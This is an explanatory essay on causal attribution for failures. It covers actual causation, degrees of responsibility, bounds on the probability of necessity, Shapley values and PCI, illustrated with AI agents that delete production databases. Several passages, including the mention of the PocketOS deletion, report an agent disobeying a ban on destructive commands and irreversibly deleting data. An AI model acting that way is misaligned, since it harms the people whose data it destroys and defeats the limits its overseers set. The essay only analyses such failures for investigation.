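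The loss depends on the faulty monitor only once the switch is repaired, so N is 1 and the monitor's degree is 1/2. The switch also gets 1/2. Alechina, Halpern and Logan (2017), in *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans*, use a version that fits the modified definition. They count the facts that make up the cause, add the number of variables that must be frozen, and divide 1 by the total. If a plan needs two tasks and nobody performed either, the structure is the same as with the monitor and the switch, and each omission again gets 1/2. Agent A's command also gets 1/2 by their count, because showing that it is a cause requires freezing one variable.

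| Factor | But-for cause | NESS test | Modified Halpern-Pearl definition | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor's fault | No | Cause | Part of a cause | 1/2 |
| Switch's fault | No | Cause | Part of a cause | 1/2 |
| Agent A's command | No | Cause | Cause | 1/2 |
| Agent B's command | No | Not a cause, if "sufficient" has Wright's stronger meaning | Not a cause | 0 |

A factor's degree of responsibility roughly reflects how much else would have had to be different before the factor mattered, and *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) reports that in this rough sense it matches how people allocate responsibility. A degree of 1/2 does not mean half of the causation or a 50% probability. The degrees of the eleven voters in the 11–0 election add up to 11/6, and those of three but-for causes of one deletion would add up to 3. *Cause, Responsibility,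 and Blame* (2014) points out that the measure does not behave like a probability. The degree also depends on the modelling. For Suzy's throw, Chockler and Halpern get 1/2 in the simple model of the bottle and 1 in the detailed one, but the detailed model also gives 1/2 if one forbids the imagined case where Billy's accurate throw misses.

When a person doesn't know all the facts, Chockler and Halpern define her "degree of blame" as her average degree of responsibility across the situations she considers possible, weighted by how probable she thinks each one is. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one rifle has a live bullet and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the rest have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. The measure leaves out intentions and alternatives, so it does not measure moral blame.

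An investigator can make the same calculation after a failure. Suppose she knows that the monitor was faulty and thinks it equally likely that the switch was faulty or working. If the switch was working, the monitor's fault was a but-for cause, with a degree of 1. If the switch was faulty too, the degree was 1/2. The average degree is 0.75. The probability that the monitor's fault was a but-for cause is 50%, and the probability that it was at least part of a cause is 100%. All three numbers are correct, so readers would learn very little from a report that gave only "75%" for the monitor.

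### Reproducing a failure and avoiding it

An engineer needs different information to reproduce a failure than to prevent it. In the monitor case, a fault in one part is enough to reproduce the loss, but preventing it takes two repairs. With the password and the missing confirmation step, both gaps are needed to reproduce the loss, and closing either one prevents it.

Two papers from 2026 apply actual causation to simulated crashes of a self-driving car, and the later one focuses on this distinction. In both, a neural network steers the car along a track with obstacles. Without looking inside the network, the researchers remove obstacles from a scene where the car crashed and rerun the simulation to see whether the car still crashes.

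In *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of obstacles that would reproduce a crash with all the others removed. (Cyber-physical systems are machines controlled by software.) They studied 32 crashes on tracks with 6 to 15 obstacles, eight at each of four levels of obstacle density. The smallest set had a median size of only two obstacles on the emptiest tracks and three on the fullest.

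Trying every combination takes many more simulation runs as obstacles are added, so they also tested a shortcut that estimates each obstacle's degree of responsibility from random trials and tries the highest-scoring obstacles first. With a final step to remove unnecessary obstacles, the shortcut found sets as small as the full search did. On tracks with 15 obstacles, it needed a median of 399 runs, including 200 for the estimates, compared with 1,152 for the full search. On tracks with six obstacles, the full search needed 64 runs and the shortcut at least 137.

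The result also depends on what counts as the same crash. In one scene, removing an obstacle made the car crash into a different one. If any crash counts as the same failure, the removed obstacle looks irrelevant, although it was involved in the original crash. Elimelech and colleagues leave this decision to the user and, for their own tests, classify crashes by which obstacle the car hit. They also exclude obstacles that the car never observed.

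*Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) added a search for what would have prevented the crash. A "sufficient explanation" is a minimal set of obstacles that reproduces the crash when placed on an empty track. A "necessary explanation" is a minimal set whose removal from the full scene prevents the crash. In the paper's illustration, obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to cause the crash, and so are obstacles 1, 5 and 6. Removing only obstacle 3 therefore doesn't prevent the crash, because obstacle 1 takes its place. Removing both 1 and 3 does prevent it, but those two alone would not reproduce it. Removing obstacle 6 also works, but that is hardly informative because it is the obstacle the car hits. Obstacles 1 and 3 are in the same position as the faulty monitor and the faulty switch.

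They tested this in two driving simulators, LiteRacer and MetaDrive, with 100 crashes on each of 15 track set-ups and 15 to 19 obstacles per scene. Ranking obstacles by estimated responsibility reduced the number of runs needed to find a necessary explanation in every set-up, but the size of the reduction varied widely. The number fell from 300 to 66 in one LiteRacer set-up, but only from 340 to 324 in one MetaDrive set-up.

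They then used these explanations to find a similar scene in which the car would not crash. They compared this method with random search and with DeCaF, an earlier method that learns from simulated passes and failures. With 400 runs allowed, random search also succeeded every time in LiteRacer, but their method usually changed the scene less. In the harder MetaDrive scenes, their method also succeeded most often, though not always.

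These results don't carry over directly to an agent that runs on a language model. Both papers assume that runs differ only when the scene differs, so a single run shows whether a set of obstacles is sufficient. If an agent deletes a database in 10% of runs, investigators would need many runs to test each combination of factors, and they would have to decide how often the failure must recur before a combination counts as sufficient.

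### Why the short circuit and not the oxygen

Even when every factor is an ordinary but-for cause, people rarely mention them all. When a house burns down after a short circuit, people call the short circuit the cause, not the oxygen, though the fire needed both.

The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré explained this in their book *Causation in the Law* (1959). People single out conditions that are abnormal in the circumstances, as well as free and deliberate human acts. Oxygen is normal in a house, but if a fire broke out in a part of a factory that the owners took care to keep free of oxygen, it would be natural to call the oxygen the cause.

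Germund Hesslow's *The Problem of Causal Selection* (1988) argues instead that the choice of cause largely depends on what the event is compared with. Someone who asks why a house burned is usually asking why it burned when other houses did not, or why it burned that night and not the night before. Oxygen was present in all of these cases, so it can't explain the difference. This account fits the database case well. The ambiguous wording stands out when the failure is compared with a run that had a clear instruction, and the password stands out when the comparison is with another company whose agent received the same wording but had a restricted password.

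Christopher Hitchcock and Joshua Knobe, in *Cause and Norm* (2009), argued that the norms that affect which factor people call the cause include moral rules and standards of proper functioning as well as what usually happens. They drew on an experiment by Knobe and Ben Fraser in which participants read about a receptionist who keeps pens on her desk. The department allows administrative assistants to take them, but professors are supposed to buy their own. In practice both take pens. One morning an assistant and a professor each take one, and later the receptionist has none left when she needs to take an important message. Participants tended to agree that the professor had caused the problem and to disagree that the assistant had, though both had done the same thing.

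Hitchcock and Knobe found the same pattern in a case where blame presumably plays no part. When a machine short-circuits because two wires touch its battery together, people prefer to name the wire that was not supposed to be there. The participants who named the professor may therefore not have been simply looking for someone to blame. Hitchcock and Knobe think the preference is useful because it directs attention to the factor it makes most sense to change.

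AI agents make the choice of norm difficult because people disagree about what to expect of them. After the PocketOS deletion, the founder pointed to failures at the suppliers, while others pointed to the agent's failure to follow its instructions. Someone who thinks an agent should always obey a ban on destructive commands will call the disobedience the cause. An engineer who expects agents to break such bans occasionally will treat the disobedience as a background condition, like oxygen in a fire, and name the access token's broad permissions as the cause. Both could be right about what happened. Investigators who must state an official "probable cause" face the same choice of norm.

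A written specification can supply the norm. In *Causal Liability in Autonomous Systems*, Aryan, Chockler and Mousavi propose a method for dividing liability among the suppliers of a machine's parts by comparing what each part did with what its specification required. In one of their examples, a car brakes with a force of 420 units, where 250 or more counts as a failure. The speedometer, the radar, a braking coefficient and the unit that calculates the force all have errors. Correcting only one of these would leave the force too high, but correcting any two of the first three would have prevented the failure. Correcting the calculating unit never changes whether the failure occurs, whichever other parts are corrected.

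The speedometer's share depends on how much correcting it reduces the excess force once one other part has been corrected. With only the radar corrected, the force is still 130 units above the limit. With only the coefficient corrected, it is 170 above. Correcting the speedometer too removes the excess in both cases, so its score is the average, 150. The radar also scores 150 and the coefficient 130. Scaled to add up to 100%, the shares are about 35%, 35% and 30%. The calculating unit gets no share, even though it was faulty.

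This is one way to give exact meaning to the claim that a factor contributed 35% of a failure, which degrees of responsibility cannot do. However, the shares depend on the threshold for failure. If braking counted as a failure only from 400 units upwards, correcting either the speedometer or the radar alone would have prevented the failure. The same method would then assign 50% to each of those two and nothing to the coefficient.

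### Whether the answer is objective

John Stuart Mill thought that people choose "the cause" from among the conditions capriciously, and the evidence about norms strengthens his complaint. If the cause a speaker names depends on which rule they think somebody broke, then a claim about the cause of a failure is partly about the speaker's standards. Two people who agree on every event in the log could name different causes, and no further evidence would show that either was wrong.

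Some of Halpern's examples make it hard to maintain that norms only affect which factor people call *the* cause, and that whether something is *a* cause is a plain matter of fact. In one example, an assassin decides at the last minute not to poison someone's coffee, and a bodyguard, who doesn't know this, adds an antidote. The intended victim survives, but most people deny that the antidote caused the survival. The equations for this case have the same form as those for a forest fire where lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match, either of which would have been enough to start it. In the fire case, people do count the lightning as a cause. Halpern concluded in 2008 that causation must involve more than the equations, and he added a ranking of situations by how normal they are. In a later version, developed with Hitchcock, an imagined situation can only show that something is a cause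 if that situation is at least as normal as what actually happened.

The better reply is that causal claims can be relative without being matters of opinion. Halpern defines causation relative to a model and its background conditions. Once an investigator has stated the variables, the alternative for comparison and the norm, anyone can check the answer. The braking shares follow from the specifications, the limit and the rule for dividing. A supplier that objects to its 35% share can challenge any of these, but it can't reasonably dismiss the result as opinion.

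This reply works well when investigators share a model and disagree about a fact, such as whether the switch was faulty. It is much less satisfying when they choose different variables. Suppose different companies made the monitor and the switch. In the simple model, the two faults together are the cause. The switch's maker proposes an extra variable for whether the switch ignored a flag, and points out that it never did, because no flag arrived. In the new model, the data is lost if the monitor is faulty or the switch ignores a flag. If we hold the extra variable at its actual value, "no", and repair the monitor, the data survives, so the monitor's fault is an actual cause. Repairing the switch instead changes nothing, and its fault is no longer part of a cause.

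The monitor's maker can reply by adding a variable for whether the monitor kept a working switch from acting. That never happened either, and including the variable makes the switch's fault the only cause. A third investigator could include separate variables for the monitor failing alone, the switch failing alone and both failing together, which makes each fault a cause in its own right. Halpern analyzes the forest fire this way, and his verdicts on the lightning and the match change with the variables he includes. He considers this a strength of his definition, because the choice of variables shows which details of the fire someone cares about. That is reasonable for a curious bystander, but less reassuring when the people choosing the variables may have to pay for the loss.

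Evidence rules out some choices. A model of agents A and B that contained only their two commands would be worse for omitting the error message that agent B received. Norms can help too. Suppose someone claims that sending the agent's request to one of two identical servers caused the deletion. Halpern's discussion of a train that takes one of two tracks to the same place shows that a suitable choice of variables can support such a claim, but only by imagining a request that goes to neither server, which is abnormal enough to disregard.

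In the dispute between the two makers, by contrast, all the variables describe the log accurately, and using them requires no mistake about how the parts work. Favouring the switch's maker because the monitor acts first would require an extra principle about timing, which the definition doesn't contain. So I see no fact that would make one of these models correct, and the reply falls short here.

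The models do give the same result for every combination of repairs. Repairing both parts would have saved the company's data, and repairing only one would not have, so the company can order both repairs. A court that has to divide the cost between the two makers must still decide which variables to use.

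## Calculating how probably a factor was necessary

Suppose the investigator in the database case has no log and doesn't know about the outdated file. She knows only that the agent deletes the production database in 10% of runs with the ambiguous instruction and in 3% with the clear one. She can use these rates to calculate a range for the probability that the ambiguity was a but-for cause of the deletion. To get a single figure, she also has to assume something she can't learn from the rates.

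### Necessity and sufficiency

Let X be 1 if the instruction was ambiguous and 0 if it was clear, and let Y be 1 if the agent deleted the database and 0 if it didn't. Pearl writes Yₓ for the value Y would have taken if someone had made the instruction ambiguous, and Yₓ′ for the value it would have taken if someone had made it clear. Both refer to the same run, with the same background conditions. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of causation*, define three quantities:

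- The probability of necessity is PN = P(Yₓ′ = 0 | X = 1, Y = 1). Given that the instruction was ambiguous and the agent deleted the database, it is the probability that the database would have survived a clear instruction.
- The probability of sufficiency is PS = P(Yₓ = 1 | X = 0, Y = 0). Given that the instruction was clear and the database survived, it is the probability that an ambiguous instruction would have led to a deletion.
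- The probability of necessity and sufficiency is PNS = P(Yₓ = 1, Yₓ′ = 0). It is the probability that a run would end in deletion with the ambiguous instruction and not with the clear one, before anyone knows what happened in that run.

After a failure, people usually want to know the probability of necessity, which is also what a plaintiff has to establish under the but-for test. This probability can be high even when the probability of sufficiency is low. In one of Tian and Pearl's examples, someone shoots a person from 1,000 metres away. Shots from that distance rarely hit, so the probability of sufficiency is low, but when one does hit, the shooter is obviously responsible.

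Sufficiency could also explain why people blame a struck match for a fire and not the oxygen. Both were necessary, but striking a match where there is oxygen nearly always starts a fire, while adding oxygen to a room rarely does, because usually nobody is striking a match there. This explanation needs only probabilities, whereas Hitchcock and Knobe's relies on norms. However, it doesn't obviously cover their example of the receptionist's pens, since the professor and the assistant each took one.

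### What the two rates allow

We assume for now that the wording is independent of everything else that affects the outcome, as it would be if a tester chose it by coin toss. Tian and Pearl call this exogeneity. Out of 1,000 runs, 100 would end in deletion if all had the ambiguous instruction, and 30 if all had the clear one. If k of these runs would end in deletion with either wording, the ambiguity is necessary for 100 − k of the 100 deletions.

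The rates only show that k is between 0 and 30. The ambiguity was therefore necessary for 100 − k of the 100 deletions, which is at least 70 and possibly all of them, so PN is between 0.70 and 1. Those 100 − k runs are among the 970 that would not make the deletion under a clear instruction, so PS is between 70/970 and 100/970, or about 0.07 and 0.10. PNS is between exactly 0.07 and 0.10.

In general, if p₁ is the failure rate with the factor and p₀ the rate without it,

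max(0, p₁ − p₀) / p₁ ≤ PN ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀) / p₁.

Dividing the same two numerators by 1 − p₀ gives the bounds for PS, and leaving them undivided gives the bounds for PNS. Tian and Pearl show that these bounds are "sharp", meaning that narrowing them requires a further assumption or more data.

Three assumptions about k give three different answers. The table shows how 1,000 runs would divide under each.

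| Assumption | Deletion with either wording | Only with the ambiguous one | Only with the clear one | With neither | PN | PS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity never prevents a deletion | 30 | 70 | 0 | 900 | 0.70 | 0.07 |
| The clear run draws fresh, independent randomness | 3 | 97 | 27 | 873 | 0.97 | 0.10 |
| No run fails with both wordings | 0 | 100 | 30 | 870 | 1 | 0.10 |

The first row assumes monotonicity, which means that no run would fail with the clear instruction but succeed with the ambiguous one. This assumption is often plausible for a poison, but less so for the wording of a request to a language model. An ambiguous request might prompt the agent to ask which database the engineer means, while a clear one might lead it straight to the outdated file, where it would find the wrong database. Unless an investigator can rule out such cases, she should report 0.70 as a minimum.

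The second row gives the same 97% as the earlier question about a fresh run with a new seed.

### Why more runs do not help

Every row of the table has 100 deletions with the ambiguous instruction and 30 with the clear one. Running the agent a million more times would give testers more precise estimates of the two rates, but it wouldn't tell them which row was right, because each run receives only one instruction. *Bounding the Probability of Causation in Mediation Analysis* (2014) makes the same point about randomised medical studies, where nobody can observe how one patient fares both with and without a treatment.

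*Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (2021) expresses all the missing information as one unknown number, which it calls "slack". In the database case, the slack is the share of runs in which the wording makes a difference in either direction. It can range from 0.07 to 0.13, and PN = (slack + 0.07) / 0.20. Slacks of 0.07, 0.124 and 0.13 give the three values in the table.

Engineers can sometimes restore a saved state and change only the instruction, but they must still decide which of the original random draws to keep. To use Tian and Pearl's formula, one first works out which background conditions are likely given the failure, then calculates how likely the outcome is to change under each. They note that the method also works if the background conditions leave the outcome partly to chance. The answer therefore depends on what counts as a background condition.

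For example, the agent opened the outdated file in 30% of the deletions that followed the ambiguous instruction. If the investigator keeps every random draw, and assumes that the same draws lead to the same deletion once the file is open, those 30% would have happened anyway and PN is 0.70. If she keeps only whether the agent opened the file, 40% of those 30% would not have happened, and PN is 0.70 + 0.12 = 0.82. If she redraws everything, including whether the agent opens the file, PN is 0.97. All three calculations use the same agent and the same failure rates.

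Information about individual runs can narrow the bounds without settling this choice. Of the 1,000 runs, 50 open the file, and 60% of those end in deletion with each wording. Since 60% and 60% add up to 120%, at least 20% of these 50 runs, or 10 runs, must fail with both wordings. At most 90 of the 100 deletions can then depend on the ambiguity, so PN lies between 0.70 and 0.90. The figure of 0.97 falls outside this range because its calculation does not hold fixed whether the run opens the file. *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (2025) gives bounds of this kind for any set of background characteristics and develops confidence intervals for them.

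The lower bound on the probability of necessity (PN) needs an interval because testers only estimate the failure rates. If they ran each wording 100 times and saw 10 deletions with one and 3 with the other, a conventional 95% interval for the bound would be from 0 to about 0.91. With 1,000 runs of each and the same proportions, it would be from about 0.55 to 0.80.

### When nobody assigned the factor at random

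So far, the wording has been independent of everything else. Now suppose that the two rates come from the company's records of 1,000 past requests, in which 500 ambiguous requests led to 50 deletions and 500 clear ones led to 15. Engineers in a hurry may write vague instructions and also leave more outdated files around, so hurry could explain part of the difference. Statisticians call this confounding. If confounding is possible, Tian and Pearl's bounds on PN from the records alone are 0 and 1, so the records don't narrow its range at all.

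Suppose that testers run an experiment on a representative sample of the same kinds of request, in the same surroundings, but make every instruction clear. The agent deletes the database in 50 out of 1,000 runs. About 15 of those deletions come from requests that were already clear, so the other 35 must come from requests that were originally ambiguous. Therefore, at most 35 of the 50 deletions originally recorded after ambiguous requests would have happened even with clear instructions, and the ambiguity was necessary for at least 15 of them, or 30%. If the experiment had produced 30 deletions, the minimum would have been 70% again, and if it had produced only 15, the ambiguity would have been necessary for all 50.

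The general formula for this minimum is

(P(Y = 1) − P(Yₓ′ = 1)) / P(X = 1, Y = 1),

which here is (0.065 − 0.05) / 0.05 = 0.30. With monotonicity, the minimum is the exact answer.

The same combination of data can also be evidence against monotonicity. If ambiguity never prevents a deletion, the recorded rate of 6.5% can't be higher than the rate in an experiment where every instruction is ambiguous. If that experiment gave only 6%, and the gap were too large to be sampling error, then either ambiguity sometimes prevents a deletion or the testers sampled the wrong requests.

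Tian and Pearl use an invented lawsuit to show how far experimental data alone can mislead. Mr. A died after choosing to take a drug. In an experiment, 16 in 1,000 people assigned to take the drug died, compared with 14 in 1,000 assigned not to, so the manufacturer claims the drug does very little harm. In ordinary use, only 2 in 1,000 people who chose the drug died, compared with 28 in 1,000 who didn't. Each set of figures seems to favour the manufacturer.

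Together they prove the plaintiff right. Suppose 1,000 people chose the drug and 1,000 didn't. According to the experiment, 28 of these 2,000 people would have died if nobody had taken the drug. But 28 people died in the group that didn't take it, which accounts for all of them. So none of those who chose the drug would have died without it, and both deaths among them were due to the drug. Apart from sampling error, the probability of necessity is 1, whereas the experimental rates alone suggest 0.125. Tian and Pearl admit that the numbers are contrived, but the example shows that people who choose a risky option can differ from those assigned to it. The same could be true of engineers who choose to give an agent vague instructions.

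### The excess risk ratio and the doubled-risk rule

The figure of 0.125 is an excess risk ratio, which is the difference between the failure rates with and without the factor, divided by the rate with it. In the database case, the ratio is (0.10 − 0.03) / 0.10 = 0.70. According to *Causes of Effects via a Bayesian Model Selection Procedure* (2018), epidemiologists have often used this ratio to express the probability that an exposure caused a case of disease. Tian and Pearl show that the ratio equals this probability if there is no confounding and the factor never prevents the outcome. If there is no confounding but the factor may sometimes prevent the outcome, the probability is at least as high as the ratio.

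In many civil cases, a plaintiff must show that the defendant's action "more probably than not" caused the harm. If exposure more than doubles the risk, the excess risk ratio is more than 50%, and courts have often treated this as the threshold for responsibility. Without confounding, a plaintiff who meets this threshold has shown that the probability of necessity exceeds 50%.

The epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland objected in 1989 to the converse inference, that if a risk is less than doubled, the probability of causation is below 50%. As *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) reports their point, a risk that is less than doubled only means that nobody can be sure the probability is above 50%. For example, suppose the clear instruction led to deletion in 6% of runs instead of 3%. The ambiguity would then multiply the risk by only 1.67, and the excess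 risk ratio would be 40%, so a court that insisted on a doubled risk would reject the claim. But the probability of necessity could be anywhere from 0.40 to 1, and would be 0.94 if the clear run drew fresh randomness.

The runs where the agent opened the outdated file are a more extreme case. The deletion rate is 60% with either wording, so the excess risk ratio is zero. But the ambiguity could have been necessary for up to two-thirds of those deletions, if different runs fail with each wording.

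When failures are rare, the rule can show that a factor probably was necessary but not that it probably wasn't. The upper bound on PN falls below 1 only when the failure rates with and without the factor add up to more than 100%. Failure rates of 10% and 3%, or even 40% and 40%, don't meet this condition. A defendant who wants to show that a factor probably wasn't necessary therefore needs other evidence, such as a log or a reason to believe that monotonicity holds.

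Counting failures can also miss causes that only make a failure happen sooner. Suppose an agent given an ambiguous instruction deletes a database on Monday, but would have deleted it on Friday if the instruction had been clear. A comparison of losses by the end of the week would show no effect, although the company lost four days' use of its data because of the ambiguity.

David Freedman and Philip Stark objected to the rule for a different reason, arguing that epidemiological evidence may not be able to prove causation in one person's case because it can't account for all of that person's characteristics. Tian and Pearl replied that if one accounted for every detail, the probability of causation would always be 0 or 1. They interpreted "more probable than not" as requiring courts to use the most specific features for which reliable data exist. By that standard, a company that has a log should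 use it.

### Several causes of one outcome

Because one outcome can have several but-for causes, their probabilities of necessity need not add up to 100%. In a talk, Luo (2026) used the common example of lung cancer in someone who smoked and worked with asbestos to illustrate a framework for quantifying each cause's share of responsibility. The framework is "posterior", meaning it starts from the fact that the person was exposed and fell ill. The following rates are invented. Out of 1,000 people, 50 get lung cancer if they smoke and are exposed to asbestos, 10 if they only smoke, 5 if they are only exposed to asbestos, and 1 if neither applies.

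If neither exposure ever prevents cancer and there is no confounding, 5 of the 50 people with both exposures who fell ill would have done so without smoking. Smoking was therefore necessary for the cancer in the other 45, or 90%. Ten of the 50 would have fallen ill without asbestos, so asbestos was necessary in 40, or 80%. The two figures add up to 170% because most of these people would have stayed healthy if either exposure had been absent, and so are included in both figures.

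The 90% is also a posterior causal effect, the average difference that smoking made to people with this history and this outcome. In *Causal Attribution Analysis for Continuous Outcomes*, Luo, Yu and colleagues extended such measures to outcomes that vary by degree and to causes that may be correlated. An investigator could use such a measure to estimate how much data a faulty instruction destroyed, whereas a yes-or-no measure would record only that some data was lost. The method requires strong assumptions, including a form of monotonicity.

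A court that has to divide compensation needs shares that add up to 100%. One solution is the Shapley value, from cooperative game theory. It is calculated by adding the causes one at a time and measuring how much each increases the outcome, then averaging over all possible orders, because the increases depend on the order. If smoking is added first, it raises the number of cancers from 1 to 10, an increase of 9. If it is added after asbestos, it raises the number from 5 to 50, an increase of 45, so its average is 27. For asbestos, the increases are 4 and 40, which average 22. Of the 50 cancers, 54% are therefore assigned to smoking, 44% to asbestos and 2% to neither.

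This is a reasonable way to divide a bill, but the 54% is a share and not a probability. The probability that smoking was necessary for one person's cancer is still 90%.

Engineers use the same averaging when a system's performance changes. *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution* (2026) describes a method that divides a change in the average of some quantity among the mechanisms that changed. If a company replaced an agent's model, scaffold and system prompt in one week and deletions became more common, it could use this method to divide the increase among the three. The result would explain why the rate rose, but the company would need other evidence to explain any particular deletion.

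### Shapley values and Probabilistic Causal Impact

The most familiar use of Shapley values in machine learning is SHAP, a tool for explaining a model's predictions. It divides the difference between one prediction and the average prediction among the model's inputs. In *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026) argue that this method can identify the wrong cause, and propose an alternative called Probabilistic Causal Impact (PCI).

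Their main example is a bank that checks the credit of male applicants and rejects all others outright. Alice, who has bad credit, applies and is rejected. The bank never looked at her credit, so the natural explanation is her gender. But neither factor passes the but-for test. A man with her credit would have failed the check, and a woman with good credit would have been rejected anyway.

Halpern's modified definition solves this by holding a variable at its actual value, as it did for the two agents that sent the same command. Alice didn't fail a credit check. If we hold that fixed and imagine that she was a man, she gets the loan, so her gender is an actual cause. However, the number of combinations that an exact search for such causes has to try grows exponentially with the number of variables.

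PCI replaces the search with random sampling from a causal model of the system. It draws a set of background conditions, some suspected factors to vary, and some other variables to freeze. It then runs the model once with those factors at their actual values and once with alternative values. In the version used for the bank, a draw scores 1 if the first run reproduces the outcome and the second changes it, and 0 otherwise. A factor's PCI score is the average of these scores over many draws, counting draws that don't vary the factor as 0.

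To test the method on a system with some randomness, Urbaniak and colleagues changed the bank's policy. The bank now checks 20% of women and 90% of men, and it sometimes overrides the result. The table shows how three measures score the two factors for Alice.

| Measure | Gender | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of necessity and sufficiency | 0.045 | 0.180 |
| SHAP | 0.107 | 0.174 |
| PCI | 0.263 | 0.199 |

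Only PCI ranks gender first, because it can freeze whether Alice failed a check. Without freezing that variable, it also ranks credit first, by 0.240 to 0.210. The other two measures are calculated correctly. The first shows that better credit would have helped Alice more than being a man, because a man with bad credit would almost always have been rejected too. That answer is more useful if Alice wants to know what to change before applying again, but PCI better explains why the bank rejected her.

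In a synthetic model with necessary, overdetermined, preempted and irrelevant factors, PCI passed all ten checks that Urbaniak and colleagues set. Exact search ran out of time at about 17 variables, while PCI handled between 73 and 145 before reaching its one-hour limit. It identified the right causes at least 85% of the time with up to 89 variables according to one passage in the paper, but only up to about 60 according to another. In a simulated epidemic where the but-for test couldn't distinguish lockdown from masks, PCI assigned lockdown about twice as much responsibility and scored it higher in 18 of 20 simulated histories. The researchers also applied PCI to a property valuation model in commercial use. Nobody knows the true causes there, so this shows only that the method can run on a large system.

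The rankings are more convincing than the scores. In one of the paper's examples, one enemy poisons a desert traveller's water and another empties his canteen, and the traveller dies of the poison. PCI gives the poisoner a score of 1/3. In a variant, the poison is fatal only 10% of the time, but investigators know it was fatal this time. The poisoner's score falls to 5/24, which Urbaniak and colleagues present as a sensible response to a less reliable poison.

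However, the score is lower because the variant adds a variable for whether the dose was fatal, which gives the method more combinations to average over and leaves less weight for the one that shows the poisoner's role most clearly. The calculation takes it as given that the dose was fatal, so it never uses the 10%. A poison that always kills would get the same score if someone listed the same extra variable. The same problem arose with the makers of the monitor and the switch, who could each improve their position by choosing variables. An investigator can use PCI to rank causes within one model, but she shouldn't present a score as the probability that a factor caused the failure.

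PCI also needs a causal model that can simulate what would have happened under different conditions. The bank's policy can be written in a few lines of equations, but a language model with its scaffold and tools is far harder to describe this way. An investigator would probably have to rerun the agent itself and decide each time what to hold fixed.

### Numbers for extreme weather

Climate scientists regularly publish figures of this kind for individual heatwaves, storms and floods. They can run climate models many times with today's greenhouse gases and many times without human influence, and count how often an event at least as severe occurs. If a certain heatwave has a 4% chance of happening each year in today's climate and would have had a 1% chance without human influence, the excess risk ratio is 75%. Scientists generally say that climate change made such a heatwave four times as likely,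 rather than that it "caused" the heatwave. This wording is appropriate because the two rates show only how much the likelihood changed.

Unlike most people investigating an AI failure, these scientists can check their models against decades of weather observations, compare results from models built by separate research groups, and define the event by a measured threshold, such as a temperature over a number of days in a particular region. Errors in the models still carry over into the published figures. An AI developer may be able to run the actual system that failed, which climate scientists can't do with the atmosphere. But the developer may have changed the system since the failure, outsiders may have no access to it, and people may not agree on which other failures count as the same kind of event.

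## How explaining a failure differs from forecasting one

A developer about to release an agent wants to know how likely it is to fail, while an investigator called in after a failure wants to know why it happened. Both can use the same two failure rates. The statistician Philip Dawid calls the developer's kind of problem "effects of causes" and the investigator's "causes of effects", and he thinks most people who study causation don't notice that they differ.

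### What each question takes as given

*Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, by Dawid and Monica Musio, sorts questions about an individual into four types. Their example is Juanita, a woman who takes the cholesterol drug Lipitor and develops diabetes. The table lists the same four questions for the database, assuming that half of all requests are ambiguous and that the requests differ in no other relevant way.

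| Type | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | The instruction is ambiguous. Will the agent delete the database? | 10% |
| Backcasting | The agent deleted the database. Was the instruction ambiguous? | 77% |
| Decision | Is it worth rewriting the instruction? | Compare 10% with 3% |
| Attribution | The instruction was ambiguous and the agent deleted the database. Did it do so because of the ambiguity? | 70% to 100% |

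The forecast is the probability of failure given that the factor is present, or P(Y = 1 | X = 1) in the notation of the previous section. The attribution is the probability that the failure would have been avoided without the factor, given that both occurred, or P(Yₓ′ = 0 | X = 1, Y = 1). Once the investigator knows that the wording was ambiguous and that the data is gone, she is uncertain only about how the two are related.

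Choosing between two options requires a forecast for each. In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), Dawid describes the study of effects of causes as "hypothetical forecasting". He says structural causal models work well for this but leave too many ambiguities when used to find the causes of effects.

The 77% is the probability that the instruction was ambiguous, not the probability that the ambiguity caused the deletion. An investigator could confirm that the instruction was ambiguous and still find that the agent deleted the database because of the outdated file. Backcasting is easy to confuse with attribution, and Laplace described its results as the probabilities of causes.

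Explaining a failure and forecasting one can even require different imagined worlds. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* describes lawsuits in which American states sought to recover the cost of treating smokers from tobacco companies that had hidden the dangers of smoking. Someone forecasting the effect of an early warning would have to allow for people living longer, which might have increased the total cost of their health care. Courts usually refused to let the companies argue this in their defence. They compared the actual cost with the cost in a world where everyone lived exactly as long but was healthier. No warning could have produced that world, so it would be useless for a forecast, but the courts considered it the fair comparison for deciding what the companies owed.

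### How far the two numbers can diverge

With the ambiguous instruction, the agent deletes the database in 10% of runs, so a forecaster should expect no deletion. If the agent deletes it anyway, the ambiguity was probably necessary for the deletion, since the bounds from the previous section imply a probability of at least 70%. Dawid and his colleagues give a similar example. Ann's headache has a 30% chance of going away within half an hour if she takes aspirin and a 12% chance if she doesn't. She should take the aspirin, though it probably won't work. If she takes it and the headache goes away in that time, the probability that the aspirin was responsible is at least 60%.

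The probability of failure can also be high when the probability of necessity is low. Suppose the company asks the agent to move all its records to a new provider, a much harder job. The agent loses some records in 96% of runs with an ambiguous instruction and in 90% with a clear one. A forecaster who knows that the instruction is ambiguous can confidently predict a failure and will be right 96% of the time. But by the same bounds, the probability of necessity is only between about 0.06 and 0.10, so an investigator who blamed the wording for a particular failure would almost certainly be wrong.

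Scale adds a complication. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of deleting a database on each run, and a company runs it 50,000 times. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one deletion is 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.3%, and the company should expect about five. Nobody could have predicted which runs would fail, and a forecast of "no deletion" was reasonable for each of them. (If the runs share a weakness, such as the same outdated file, deletions will tend to come in clusters, and the chance of getting through with none is higher.)

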